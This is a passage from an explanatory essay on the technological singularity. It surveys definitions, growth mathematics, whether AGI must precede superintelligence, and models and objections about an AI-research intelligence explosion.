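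Kurzweil doesn't expect a real break in the curve. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that growth rates will remain finite and that the change will look like a rupture only to people who haven't enhanced themselves. But in Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he comes much closer to Vinge, describing 2045 as the point where "we no longer have control of AI" and comparing it to something in physics that exceeds our understanding.

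### Three schools and their conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, divides discussions of the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of the *accelerating change* school, which he associates with Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The school's strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive.

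The *event horizon* school is Vinge's. It is named after the boundary around a black hole, from inside which no light reaches an outside observer. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is *absolutely* unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. In Yudkowsky's example, anyone who could predict every move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But the claim has a limit, since a beginner who can't predict the moves can still predict that Deep Blue will beat an ordinary player.

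The *intelligence explosion* school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, centers on the feedback loop that Good described. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and progress surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. If each improvement led to 1.1 others, the process would keep growing, but at 0.9, 100 initial improvements would bring the total to only 1,000 before the process died out.

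The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, while assuming that smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that nobody can forecast what happens after such minds exist. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because those minds would work at the speed of transistors and break the old trend. The explosion and event-horizon claims also conflict, since the explosion claim predicts what happens after smarter-than-human minds arrive: the ascent will reach superintelligence and then meet physical limits.

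Because these accounts conflict, nobody can work out the order of the milestones by simply combining Kurzweil's date with Good's mechanism and Vinge's unpredictability. Kurzweil's date depends on a trend continuing through the arrival of superhuman AI. If Good's intelligence explosion happened in its strong form, that date would be far too late.

The wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, lists the same three schools. According to the entry, "singularity" on the related site Less Wrong mainly refers to the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky also complains of a "fourth meaning", in which readers remember only that some strange people expect something enormous to happen.

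### Nine meanings

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, made a longer catalogue while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He found nine meanings in the literature:

- *accelerating change*, which may be exponential or faster
- *self-improving technology*, where better technology speeds up the development of more technology
- an *intelligence explosion*
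- the *emergence of superintelligence*, whether or not an explosion follows
- a *prediction horizon*
- a *phase transition* to a new form of organisation, such as a society of artificial minds
- a *complexity disaster*, where growing interconnection raises the rewards but also the instability until a crisis comes
- an *inflexion point*, when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down
- *infinite progress* in a finite time

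Defining the singularity as an inflexion point almost reverses the usual meaning, because the singularity is then the moment when acceleration ends. Yudkowsky objects that this is only a definition, with no argument for why that moment would matter. Another definition is infinite progress, which Sandberg says few people, if any, consider plausible.

Sandberg adds that a singularity in some of these senses may be local or global, and may unfold on any timescale from computer time to historical time. Authors also disagree about whether the important thing is a moment or a process. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) calls the singularity "an event or phase".

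In his simplest model, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level while human intelligence stays fixed. People barely notice differences far below their own level, so the machines seem to make no progress for decades before they pass through the narrow human range and exceed it. The public would experience the emergence of superintelligence as a sudden leap, even though there had been no intelligence explosion.

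### How growth can reach infinity by a fixed date

The mathematical meaning is the most precise. Let x be a quantity that grows, such as the amount of computing power in the world, and let dx/dt be its speed of growth at time t. Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = kx

The growth rate k stays the same however large x becomes. If k is 0.1 a year, x doubles about every seven years, and this can go on for ever without x becoming infinite at any date. A slightly larger exponent changes that:

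dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

Here ε is any number above zero. The growth rate is now kx^ε, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives

(x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε)) / ε = kt

As x heads for infinity, x^(−ε) shrinks to zero and drops out. What remains gives the date at which x becomes infinite:

t* = 1 / (ε k x₀^ε)

With x₀ = 1, k = 0.1 a year and ε = 0.5, t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.1), or 20 years. Both curves start at the same value and speed but soon separate.

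| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 18 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 19 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 19.9 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

On the hyperbolic curve, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

A curve can grow fast without ever reaching a singularity, or reach one only after a long time. An exponential curve with k = 1 has no singularity, yet it would pass three million by year 15, when the hyperbolic curve has only reached 16. With ε = 0.01 instead of 0.5, the hyperbolic curve still has a singularity, but it is 1,000 years away.

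A rising growth rate does not always lead to infinity. Sandberg gives the example of a quantity x whose growth rate is 1 + log x. It grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm makes it reach infinity in finite time. A tiny difference in the assumed strength of the feedback therefore determines whether the model contains a singularity, and nobody can measure the feedback between technology and research anywhere near that precisely.

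In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff applied this kind of growth to AI research. In his model, as Sandberg presents it, AI systems with near-human ability join the community of computer scientists. A larger community improves computers faster, and better computers make each additional AI researcher cheaper. If early spending adds as many AI researchers each year as there were people in the original community, the model reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth, it takes more than 21. The model starts when AI is already close to human level, so Solomonoff assumed, rather than proved, that something like AGI must come before the singularity.

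### Why no physical quantity becomes infinite

In the 20-year example, x would be about 53 million one day before t* and about 400,000 trillion one second before. At least one of the equation's assumptions would have failed long before then. For instance, it assumes that every gain contributes to further growth immediately, but real gains have to wait for factories, experiments and training runs. If growth today depends on the value of x a month ago, x can still rise extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

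Space and matter also limit growth. Even if a civilisation expands at the speed of light, the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time, so its resource use cannot keep growing exponentially. Sandberg notes that limits on knowledge are less obvious, but physics does limit how much information can be stored. A one-kilogram object one metre across can hold at most about 10^43 bits, which still leaves enormous room for growth.

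The equations are still useful despite this. Mathematical singularities in theories of gravity mark the limits of those theories, which physicists still use. Sandberg similarly treats infinity in a growth model as a sign that another factor will take over or that growth will change character near that date. He criticises people who dismiss every technological singularity as unphysical because they assume it must be a mathematical one.

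As a real example, several authors fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in which more people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and growth is therefore proportional to the square of the population. The curve seemed to fit centuries of history well, but population has grown more slowly than it predicts since about 1970, so the good fit didn't make the date reliable.

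Genewein and colleagues note in a footnote that people now commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of a rapid AI takeoff even when growth is only exponential, or faster than exponential but without a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil was already using the word this way in 2005, since growth rates in his model rise exponentially but never become infinite. Sandberg finds it odd that computing resources in Kurzweil's model grow at their own steady pace. If greater knowledge also increased those resources, the model would have a finite-time singularity.

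### Looking for a singularity in the data

Kurzweil supports his trend with lists of important events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. He combined fifteen lists from different sources so that the result wouldn't depend on his own choices. But the people who made those lists all lived recently, and Sandberg points out that recent events are better recorded and may seem more dramatic. Either bias would make the gaps shrink even if change were steady.

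Different people have also drawn different curves. The physicist Theodore Modis fitted milestones from such lists to an S-curve and found that the present was near its midpoint, with slower growth to come. Kurzweil plotted the same data and found that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation," based on only five data points, converges on the year 2053.

Economic output is better evidence because it is at least a measurable quantity. The economist Robin Hanson found that a few exponential eras fit estimates of world output over two million years better than a hyperbola does. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The growth rate is roughly constant within each era, which contradicts continuous acceleration, but the jumps between eras are huge. If each era lasts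 for a similar number of doublings, another jump would come sometime this century. This pattern fits the phase-transition sense much better than it fits Kurzweil's smooth curve, although it rests on only two past jumps.

Sandberg acknowledges that long-run historical data probably can't settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Both might begin with a machine that has no precedent in the data. Evidence for them would have to come from how much AI systems speed up AI research and how accurate forecasts are once superhuman systems exist.

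| Sense | Main author | What would count as evidence | Datable threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in human affairs | Von Neumann, through Ulam | Familiar institutions and ways of life cannot continue | No; historians would choose a date afterwards |
| Intelligence explosion | Good | Machines design better machines, and each round of improvement leads to more than one further round | Partly; the first ultraintelligent machine has a date, but the explosion is a process |
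| Superhuman intelligence | Vinge | A machine, network or enhanced human far surpasses the best human minds | Yes, once people agree on a test |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | Forecasts fail on questions that forecasters used to answer well | No; it differs from question to question |
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Measured growth rates keep rising across many technologies | Only by convention, such as a billionfold increase |
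| Inflexion point | Modis, in Sandberg's catalogue | Growth reaches its fastest point and then slows | Yes, but only in hindsight |
| Infinite growth | Solomonoff's model, in Sandberg's account | Growth follows a hyperbolic curve with no sign of slowing | Yes, t* in the equation, but reality would leave the curve first |

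## Does AGI have to come before superintelligence?

In the popular sequence, AGI comes before ASI, and a short argument seems to prove this without any facts about technology. An ASI is general and far better than humans, so it is also at least as good as humans and qualifies as an AGI. The first ASI would therefore also be an AGI, which means AGI can't arrive later than ASI. Erler and Müller (2023) rely on the same link in *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to improve human thinking, when they write that superintelligence in the strict sense "entails a form of artificial general intelligence".

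The argument works only if AGI means *at least* human level and requires no ability that ASI doesn't. Some pairs of published definitions don't meet these conditions. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in "practically every field", which allows a few gaps, while the AGI exam of Hendrycks and colleagues allows none. A machine that outperformed every expert at everything except understanding sound could be an ASI by Bostrom's definition and still score only 90% on the exam, in which case ASI would come before AGI.

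Definitions based on learning cause a similar problem. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that the standard definitions of superintelligence conflate competence with the capacity to learn, though a system can be strong in one and weak in the other. A system might become superhuman in every existing field by training on enormous amounts of data and still learn a new card game more slowly than a child. It would then meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but not ARC Prize's definition of AGI. One can reply that an ASI must also excel at learning, in which case the slow learner isn't an ASI yet and AGI still comes first.

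These mismatches are reasons to repair a definition, but we learn little about AI from them. The argument holds under definitions like those of Genewein and colleagues, which avoid the mismatches by requiring median human performance on *most* cognitive tasks for AGI and superhuman performance on *virtually all* tasks for ASI.

### Both lines on the same day

But it only shows that AGI can't come after ASI. A single system could still reach both levels on the same day, leaving no months or years in which the world had human-level machines and nothing better.

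Reaching superintelligence without first reaching AGI would take an enormous jump if machines improved at everything at the same rate, but their abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues argue that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start. AISafety.info also expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at all of them.

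It is hard to tell from outside how close such an uneven system is to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system ahead of humans in 80% of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains in the last 20%.

Repairing one weakness could have a large effect because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, complex tasks rarely draw on a single ability. For example, a system might read and reason better than any lawyer but be unable to run a six-month lawsuit because it forgets the case every night. Developers can work around this by feeding the whole file back in each morning, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider such workarounds expensive and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If someone gave the system a lasting memory, it would skip the stage of being an average lawyer and become one who reads and reasons better than all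 the others.

The repaired ability might also end up better than a human's. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds, including exact copying of everything a system remembers and fast sharing of experience between copies. Even a machine with human-like memory could therefore collect what a thousand copies had learned in a thousand different cases, which no human lawyer can do.

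How far this applies depends on what the last weakness is. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes systems that are superhuman in closed tasks but brittle in open ones, where goals conflict, information is missing and norms are ambiguous. This brittleness affects nearly all real work. It may well have no single fix, and a machine that overcame it gradually would spend years passing through the human range.

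The answer also depends on how superintelligence (ASI) is defined. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, and it is hard to see how one repair could take a system from below the median human to that level. Bostrom sets a much lower bar, well above the best individual minds. A very short AGI period is plausible under a strict definition of AGI and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but skipping that period entirely would take some luck.

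### Superhuman services without a general agent

Drexler describes a future that seems to depart more clearly from the usual order, in which AGI comes before superintelligence. In his model, *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), people build many AI systems, each for a limited task. A translation service might have superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, because that knowledge improves translations, but only translate. Other services coordinate the specialized ones.

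One of the services develops new services. It interprets a request, asks for clarification, suggests designs, builds and tests the result, and monitors it afterwards. If a farmer wanted a program to plan irrigation and none existed, this service would produce one. The collection could therefore come ever closer to covering every task that people do, at a superhuman level, even though no agent in it was general. Drexler thinks self-improving AGI agents would be harder to build and would add little value. He expects high-level services to precede them, so the first AGI agents would appear in a world that already had superintelligent abilities.

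If "AGI" means a single general agent, superintelligence comes first in this model and AGI may never come at all. A natural reply is that a complete set of services *is* a general system under another name. Drexler more or less accepts this. His slides for the talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) include the line "Automated service development is general intelligence". In another talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he explains that the C in CAIS ("comprehensive") corresponds to the G in AGI ("general"), and that he avoids the term "AGI" because people take it to mean an agent. So he denies that a general *agent* must come first, which is compatible with the argument from definition.

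The reply holds only if there is a reason to count the whole collection as one system. In 1998 Bostrom refused to count companies or the scientific community this way, because they are not intellects and because they do worse than one brain at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A set of AI services could avoid the conversation problem, because one of them could talk to the user while it consulted the others. It is harder to say whether the set is an intellect, but Bostrom later accepted collective superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances.

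*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) goes further and argues that an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules would be genuine general intelligence even if no organising principle united them. Citing evidence about human experts, it argues that a standard that excluded the archipelago would also exclude most human achievement. This seems too generous if the list of modules is fixed, because the archipelago could not handle new kinds of task. Drexler's collection has a stronger claim to generality because it includes a service for adding modules, though that claim depends mostly on how well the service works.

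AGI might also arrive in this form first. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that general ability could emerge from a network of agents that individually fall short of AGI. They call this "patchwork AGI". (The invented machine Patchwork, discussed earlier, was a single system.) In their example, an agent asked for a financial analysis has a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. It then writes the report, which none of them could have produced alone. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about teams in general, arguing that workers with complementary skills have a combined profile that no single member has.

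Tomašev and colleagues think the network could become patchwork AGI gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for distributing tasks. In the sudden case, AGI and superintelligence might arrive together. If the specialists were already superhuman, the program that made the network general could also make it superhuman in most fields, without any improvement to the specialists. The network might even fill its gaps by hiring people for narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would count that as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the machines still set the objectives. They warn that there may be no clear moment of arrival, so it could be impossible to tell, even afterwards, which milestone came first.

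Tomašev and colleagues argue that cost favours specialist models, because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks. But developers now commonly make specialist models by adapting large general ones, so a world full of superhuman services built without general models is harder to imagine than it was in 2019.

### A narrow AI researcher

An AI might become better than any human at AI research while still being poor at teaching children or reading an X-ray. The writer Holden Karnofsky coined the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can automate human research and development. According to AISafety.info's summary, he thinks such a system would be enough to cause explosive effects even if it didn't qualify as AGI.

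The narrow researcher wouldn't be an ASI either, but it might design one. If the first general system it produced was superhuman from the start, no human-level AGI would have existed. ASI still wouldn't have come before AGI, because the new system would be the first example of both. But AGI would have played no part in creating ASI, so the case counts against AGI as a *causal* prerequisite, though it doesn't affect the argument from definition.

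Automating AI research could produce superintelligence before AGI only if research ability can far exceed general ability. Drexler's model makes this seem more plausible, since it treats research as a collection of tasks that developers can automate one at a time. By 2017 researchers had programs that discovered better network designs and training algorithms, though none was remotely general. But people still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

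A laboratory might be able to keep improving a model's research skills without making it much better at anything else. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) offers some support for this. It reviews more than 2,000 publications on language models, about half of which aim to improve performance in particular domains, and concludes that such gains don't improve general reasoning. The evidence is thin, because counting what papers try to achieve doesn't measure whether skills transfer, and the review is older than the current models.

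However, AI research is broad for a supposedly narrow domain. A researcher has to choose worthwhile questions, read other people's work, write code, make sense of ambiguous results and remember what failed last month. A system that did all this better than every human would have most of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, though it might lack good hearing or vision. Without those it would fail their test, but it could easily meet the more lenient standard of Genewein and colleagues. Such a system is therefore a convincing exception only under strict definitions of AGI.

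Developers might also avoid human-level generality on purpose. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities, and that there is no reason for the most capable machines to be good at the same things as people. It proposes building systems that adapt very quickly to important tasks, including tasks no human can do. Such a system could remain bad at tasks nobody considered important. Still, a system that could master any important task on demand would be general in ARC Prize's sense, or close to it.

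### Superhuman at one thing

Superintelligence can also easily come before AGI if it doesn't have to be general. Erler and Müller report that Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans in one area and are useless outside it. Their examples are AlphaZero and Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so superintelligence in this sense has existed for nearly thirty years.

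Most definitions of superintelligence exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Arbital's *Superintelligent* grades performance within a domain from subhuman to optimal and reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems that are strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in *every* cognitive domain. (It includes "optimal" because in a game like noughts and crosses, even a superintelligence could only draw against a careful opponent.) This usage is better because if one domain were enough, a pocket calculator would be a superintelligence, and we can already describe Deep Blue as "superhuman at chess".

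The question is harder for broad domains. Erler and Müller don't think an AI adviser that reasons about moral questions better than any human expert would have to be an AGI. But they doubt that advice on money, careers or health takes more complex reasoning than sound moral advice, so they expect anyone who could build the moral adviser could build the others. They leave open whether a group of such systems could remain stable or AGI would soon follow.

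### Superintelligence that isn't artificial

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a machine built from scratch. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of his 2014 book, lists five routes to it: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Vinge's routes overlap with these. If biological enhancement or better organisation produced superintelligence first, it would exist without AGI. It wouldn't be *artificial* superintelligence, so the rule that an ASI is also an AGI would still hold. But if at least one of these two routes works, superintelligence in general doesn't need AGI to come first.

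According to *SRG 4*, the same reading group's summary of the next part of the book, Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One method is to repeat embryo selection many times within a single generation. In the discussion below the summary, a reader objects that even a person far more intelligent than von Neumann would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. That person might not meet Bostrom's own requirement of superiority in practically every field.

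Bostrom considers brain-computer interfaces unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Implants carry serious health risks, eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels into the brain, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another also looks infeasible, because each brain represents concepts differently. Erler and Müller are also cautious about Elon Musk's hope of reaching "superhuman intelligence" with implants, and note that the details remain unclear.

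Organisations have been improving for centuries through better communication and incentives and less bureaucracy, and Bostrom thinks a large network of people might eventually become superintelligent. Another reader in the same discussion argues that a team of humans with ever better weak AI has no upper limit. Someone replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Bostrom expects most of the routes to end in machine superintelligence anyway.

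Whole brain emulation, copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer, is the borderline case. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom wrote that such an upload would at first work exactly like the original brain but could run much faster, which would make it weakly superintelligent. If its makers ran it at high speed from the start, it would immediately be both a human-level mind and a speed superintelligence. It would also be the first AGI, if a copied human brain is artificial enough to count as AI.

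## How could AGI lead to superintelligence?

Even if every ASI is an AGI by definition, AGI may not be sufficient for ASI. That depends on whether human-level machines could produce better ones. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into separate premises, so that critics have to say which one is false.

### Chalmers's premises

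Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His AI is roughly AGI, and his AI++ is ASI.

1. There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
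3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't show that ASI would follow AGI within months. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have. For example, a war might destroy the laboratories, governments might forbid the work, or the machines might not want to build successors.

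Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how the first human-level AI is created. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't give parents cleverer children. Brain emulation may have the same limitation, since a better copying technique only gives a more accurate copy. Machine learning looks much more extendible, because developers can add computing power and data or improve the learning algorithm. But a system that learned only by imitating people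 might stop improving once it neared the level of the best humans.

The third premise is that machines slightly more intelligent than humans will lead to vastly more intelligent ones. Chalmers supports this with a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, it builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 25th machine will be almost eleven times as intelligent as the people who built the first. But if each gain is half the size of the last (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than those people, even though each machine improves on its predecessor.

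Nobody has a scale on which those percentages mean much, but Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't need one. It requires a self-amplifying ability, such as skill at designing AI, in which each gain helps produce proportional further gains. It also requires other abilities to rise along with that one. This version partly answers Müller's complaint about ranking all minds on a single dimension, but it adds a way for the argument to fail, because machines might become superb at designing AI and stay mediocre at medicine or diplomacy.

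Chalmers also considers structural obstacles. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level, human-level machines might fall just short of being able to start improving themselves, or returns might diminish, as in the 21% example. Whether these obstacles exist is mostly an empirical question, and the answer depends on how developers try to get beyond AGI.

### Four routes and their obstacles

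Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to ASI. Only one of them, recursive improvement, matches Chalmers's third premise. The other three don't need an AI that designs its successor.

*Scaling* means continuing to use present methods with more resources. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in computing hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. They round the product, 11.25, down to a tenfold yearly increase in *effective compute*. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

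Investment can't grow that fast indefinitely. Even without that growth, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This would make existing abilities cheaper but might not create new ones. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute produces only one step a year. More advanced models might also need so much more computing that they use up the savings. Good training data could also run out, though developers may be able to replace it with data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

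A *new paradigm*, meaning a different kind of algorithm, would matter most if scaling stalled. Genewein and colleagues think present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. A large workforce of AGIs could search for a replacement, but the date of a discovery is much harder to predict than the growth of computing power.

*Multi-agent collectives* would use cheap computing to run large numbers of AI workers. With 10 billion times as much effective compute, developers could run 10 billion copies for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They would still have to make the group more intelligent than its members. A thousand mathematicians can check a thousand separate cases at once, but they can't write one short proof a thousand times faster. Some tasks might still need people, who would slow down the rest of the work, and developers might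 use much of the new computing power for simulations or research instead.

*Recursive improvement* could speed up the other three routes, because AI systems doing AI research might find more efficient algorithms, new paradigms and better ways to organise agents. It would face many of the same obstacles, and progress would also be slowed by the time that experiments and training runs take.

### A model of the research loop

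A small model shows when this loop would accelerate and when it would fade. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that developers get from a fixed stock of chips. Let E be cumulative research effort, all the research work that people and machines have done so far. Each doubling of E brings r doublings of S, so in suitable units

S = E^r

Now suppose that AI systems do all AI research and the stock of chips stays the same. Every doubling of S then doubles the amount of research they do in a month. But better software is also harder to find. To double S, the researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since the workforce has doubled in the meantime, the length of each doubling changes by a factor of

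2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Here are the first five doublings for three values of r, if the first one takes six months.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3.0 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 6 months | 96 months |
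| Total for five | 17 months | 30 months | 186 months |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so all the doublings together take a finite time of 6/(1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. This is hyperbolic growth again, and real software would reach some limit before then. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.5, better AI still helps research, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. AI systems improve their successors in all three cases, but only r = 2 gives an intelligence explosion.

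The model starts when AI research is fully automated, which may not be when AGI arrives. The median human can't do AI research, so a system could meet Genewein and colleagues' median-human standard for AGI years before it could automate that research. Under a stricter definition of AGI, a narrow system built for AI research might automate it before any AGI existed.

### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. They found values above 1 more often than below it, though with wide uncertainty, and concluded that the loop could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a central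 estimate of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Outcomes differ widely across that range. If the first doubling takes six months, all the doublings together take about 15 months at r = 3.6 and about 55 months at r = 1.2. At r = 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so the loop soon has little effect.

The value of r will fall as software approaches the best that a given chip can do, because improvements must become harder to find. If r starts above 1, it will eventually drop below 1, and whether the loop reaches ASI depends on how many doublings happen before then.

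Training a new model may take months, however quickly its designers think. Eth and Davidson expected this to slow the acceleration but not prevent it, because a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

The stock of chips doesn't have to stay fixed either. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025), also from Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI can improve its own software, design better chips, or help produce more of them. A *software* intelligence explosion uses only the first loop. An *AI-technology* explosion adds chip design, and a *full-stack* explosion adds chip production as well.

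These loops run at different speeds. A laboratory can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but a new chip has to be manufactured first, and a new factory takes years to build. A software explosion could therefore happen within months inside a single company, while a full-stack explosion would need power stations, raw materials and machinery from much of the world.

If r for software turned out to be 0.8, improvements in software alone would fade, but they might still accelerate when combined with the better and more numerous chips produced by the slower hardware loops. Someone who doubts that AGI would *ever* lead to ASI through recursive improvement therefore needs an objection to the hardware loops as well.

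### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad raises several objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The first is that growth that keeps accelerating over many rounds is a strong assumption, which its defenders need to support, and he thinks they have given too little evidence for it. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is an example, because most of what Chalmers says about machines that design machines would also fit small gains that soon die out.

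Growth in software efficiency has to last only long enough to reach ASI, but nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from ASI. At r = 2, five doublings take 17 months and make software 32 times as efficient. If an ASI has to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, reaching it may take many more than five doublings.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. His best-known evidence is from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI systems that do research face the same trend, each generation will have a harder job than the last.

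The r model already accounts for diminishing returns, and the chip figures fit it well. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which suggests an r of nearly 5. This estimate is crude because it uses the number of researchers each year instead of their cumulative effort. Still, r can stay well above 1 even when returns diminish a great deal. The example is better evidence for the chip-design loop than for the software loop, where r seems to be lower and the data are worse.

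Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponentially more computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement in chess programs and weather forecasts. But whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The self-improvement loop depends on how much useful research a better system does, which neither ratings nor odds measure.

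### Waiting for experiments

Thorstad's remaining worry about research is bottlenecks, where one slow part holds back the whole process. In AI research, the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. Suppose a project spends 60% of its time on thinking and programming and 40% waiting for experiments to finish. Even infinitely fast researchers would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. If a million AI researchers have to share the same chips, most of them may be waiting for their turn.

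Defenders of a software explosion reply that better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a test model takes half as much computing to train, the laboratory can train twice as many. Skilled AI researchers might also choose experiments better, stop failures earlier and learn more from small models. This works only as long as small experiments predict the results of large ones, and developers sometimes find that they don't.

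Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the dispute with data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, research labour can replace computing power. But when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, meaning that laboratories need both. The compute objection is therefore serious, and historical data haven't resolved it.

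### What AI systems do in the laboratories

By 2026 the laboratories were publishing their own measurements. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.

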